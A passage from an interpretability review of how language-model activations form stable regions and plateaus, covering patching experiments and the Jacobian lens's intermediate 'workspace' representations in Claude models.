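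Plateaus show that activations can be far apart and still produce similar outputs. They don't show that two real contexts whose activations are 40 degrees apart have similar predictions, because the points on a plateau come from random rotations and probably don't correspond to any text. The original experiments suggested that a rotation towards another real activation leaves the plateau sooner than a random rotation does. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference.

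### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real activation to another. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If A and B are the activations after the first layer at the last tokens of two prompts, they ran the model on the first prompt and replaced A with

A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

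They then measured how far the final activation had moved from its original value, as a share of its total movement when α reached 1. The examples below come from Qwen2-0.5B.

| Shared beginning | Last word | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | Sudden jump |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | Sudden jump |
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | Nearly steady |
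| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | Nearly steady |

For the first two pairs, the output hardly changed at either end and switched abruptly in between. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activations in each of these pairs occupy different "stable regions", while pairs whose output changed almost steadily probably share one. They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while randomly initialised models showed almost no jump. The results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

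They interpret the regions as semantic distinctions and also report that activations from different regions lead to different next tokens. Their examples can't show whether the regions track meaning or continuations, because the two vary together. "Breathtaking" and "spectacular" are similar in meaning and can precede the same nouns, while "was very" and "was in" differ in meaning and lead to different words ("quiet" and "a").

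The pair about the phone call slightly favours the continuation account. "Her" and "him" are closely related pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, but their activations fell into different regions, and the most likely next token was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". A supporter of the semantic account could reply that "her" can mean "belonging to her", which "him" cannot.

In larger Qwen2 models, the similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. If so, boundaries may form wherever predictions differ, including between near-synonyms.

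The layer and the patching method also limit what we can learn about contexts from the regions. When α reaches 1, the model has the second prompt's activation at the last position but still has the first prompt's earlier tokens. After only one layer, that activation mostly reflects the last token, so the regions may largely separate tokens. Changing activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, rather than the first, made the transition smoother, but there was still a jump.

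A better test would repeat the experiment at a middle layer with the passages from the first section that all end in "was". It would check whether the merger passage shares a region with the surgery passage or with the passage about the new company's name.

### How later layers sharpen the boundaries

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) report in *Activation Plateaus* that plateaus form gradually over many layers. They gave GPT-2 Large pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, and moved the activation in small steps from its value for one text to its value for the other. The more layers between the change and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary. Holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect, but holding the feedforward outputs fixed removed the plateaus entirely.

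This process changes neighbourhoods because points that are evenly spaced at the start bunch together around the two original activations as they pass through the network. If the boundaries coincide with changes in prediction, the feedforward networks will pull together activations with similar predictions and push apart those with different ones, as the continuation account requires for later layers. If the boundaries coincide with changes in meaning, the same process will produce semantic neighbourhoods. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that the boundaries may be semantic but don't test this. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the gradual sharpening by changing activations at layer 2 and measuring the response at the second-to-last layer.

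Finlayson and colleagues extended the evidence to newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They traced a circle through two activations taken from web text and other documents, passed each point on the circle through several layers, and measured how fast the output changed along the circle. It changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, so the layers were stretching the space between them.

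Artificial vectors with similar statistics generally had no such barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stable regions are therefore not limited to the older models. But the real activations came from random positions in random documents, so most pairs differed in current token, topic and prediction at once.

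A test on refusals came closer to isolating the continuation. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one region and those from compliant answers into another. Moving a single activation into the refusal region could make the model refuse a harmless request. The request hadn't changed, so being in that region evidently affects the reply and doesn't just reflect what the user asked. But the researchers found the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the move may also have added the model's usual representation of a harmful request.

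### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a measurement in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method starts with a Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in a final activation changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. A Jacobian for one text also reflects how the model uses the activation in that particular text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 text sequences, and over the effects on both the current position t and later positions t′:

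J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t.

To apply the lens, they multiply an activation h by this matrix, normalise the result and apply the unembedding W:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) h ) ).

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, the highest-ranked tokens are those that the activation would tend to make more likely across many contexts, immediately or later in the text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives interpretable results from an earlier layer.

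For most of the network, the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want to find intermediate results. In their tests on two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for a known intermediate result affected the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

### Neither the input nor the next token

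Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. The lens gives a direction for each word at each layer. If V contains these two directions as columns, c holds the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps the two coordinates, the new activation is

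h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed to "6". On 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate word made the corresponding new answer the most likely 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared swaps of intermediate words with direct swaps of answers. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier, which suggests that they changed a step on the way to the answer.

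Other intermediate results are easier to tell apart from both the input and the output. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. In another test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top lens token was "orange" at several layers. The rest of "crookedly" became the top token only in the final layers.

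The same information can also affect some outputs and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When the model was prompted for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When prompted to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. Something outside the swapped directions must therefore be able to keep the text in Spanish.

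Gurnee and colleagues call the representations found by the lens a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. The lens shows little that researchers can interpret in earlier layers, and mostly shows the next token in later ones. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't tell whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

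An experiment that didn't rely on the lens found a change at the same depth. The researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply between them, much as in the experiments on stable regions.

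This is some evidence against the idea that neighbourhoods reflect only which token is likely to come next, because a full stop could easily follow either country. But the countries' names are also different tokens, so the switch could reflect a difference in tokens, meanings or longer continuations.

### Beyond a choice between two accounts

Both accounts can loosely explain "spider". The semantic account can treat it as the meaning of "the animal that spins webs", and the continuation account can treat it as a word that might appear later. The continuation account fits the lens better, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on present and future output. Both accounts explain 21 in the arithmetic problem less well, because 21 is the value of only one part of the expression and the model gives the answer without writing 21. Neighbourhoods could therefore also reflect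 the intermediate steps of a computation.

Three prompts that end in the same word would help test this. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leads to "8", as does "The number of sides on a stop sign is". "The usual prey of the animal that spins webs is" leads to a different word but, like the first prompt, requires the model to identify a spider. If intermediate results strongly affect distance, the two spider prompts should be closest in the middle layers, and the two that lead to "8" should be closest near the output. The spider prompts also share a topic and several words, so the test would also need a control prompt that mentions webs without requiring the model to identify the animal.

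Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that ordinary distance may miss these intermediate results. The workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. In a separate test, they split the representation of a concept into its workspace part and the rest, then used each part, scaled to the same size, to try to change which item the model named from a category. As in the softmax example, changes of equal distance had very different effects. The workspace part brought the intended word into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, and the rest did so in 5%.

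Suppose the workspace part makes up 10% of an activation's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest. A second activation with the same workspace part but an unrelated remainder has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the first. A third with the same remainder but an unrelated workspace part has a cosine similarity of 0.9. A nearest-neighbour search would choose the third, even if its workspace part contained "ant" instead of "spider" and the model answered "6".
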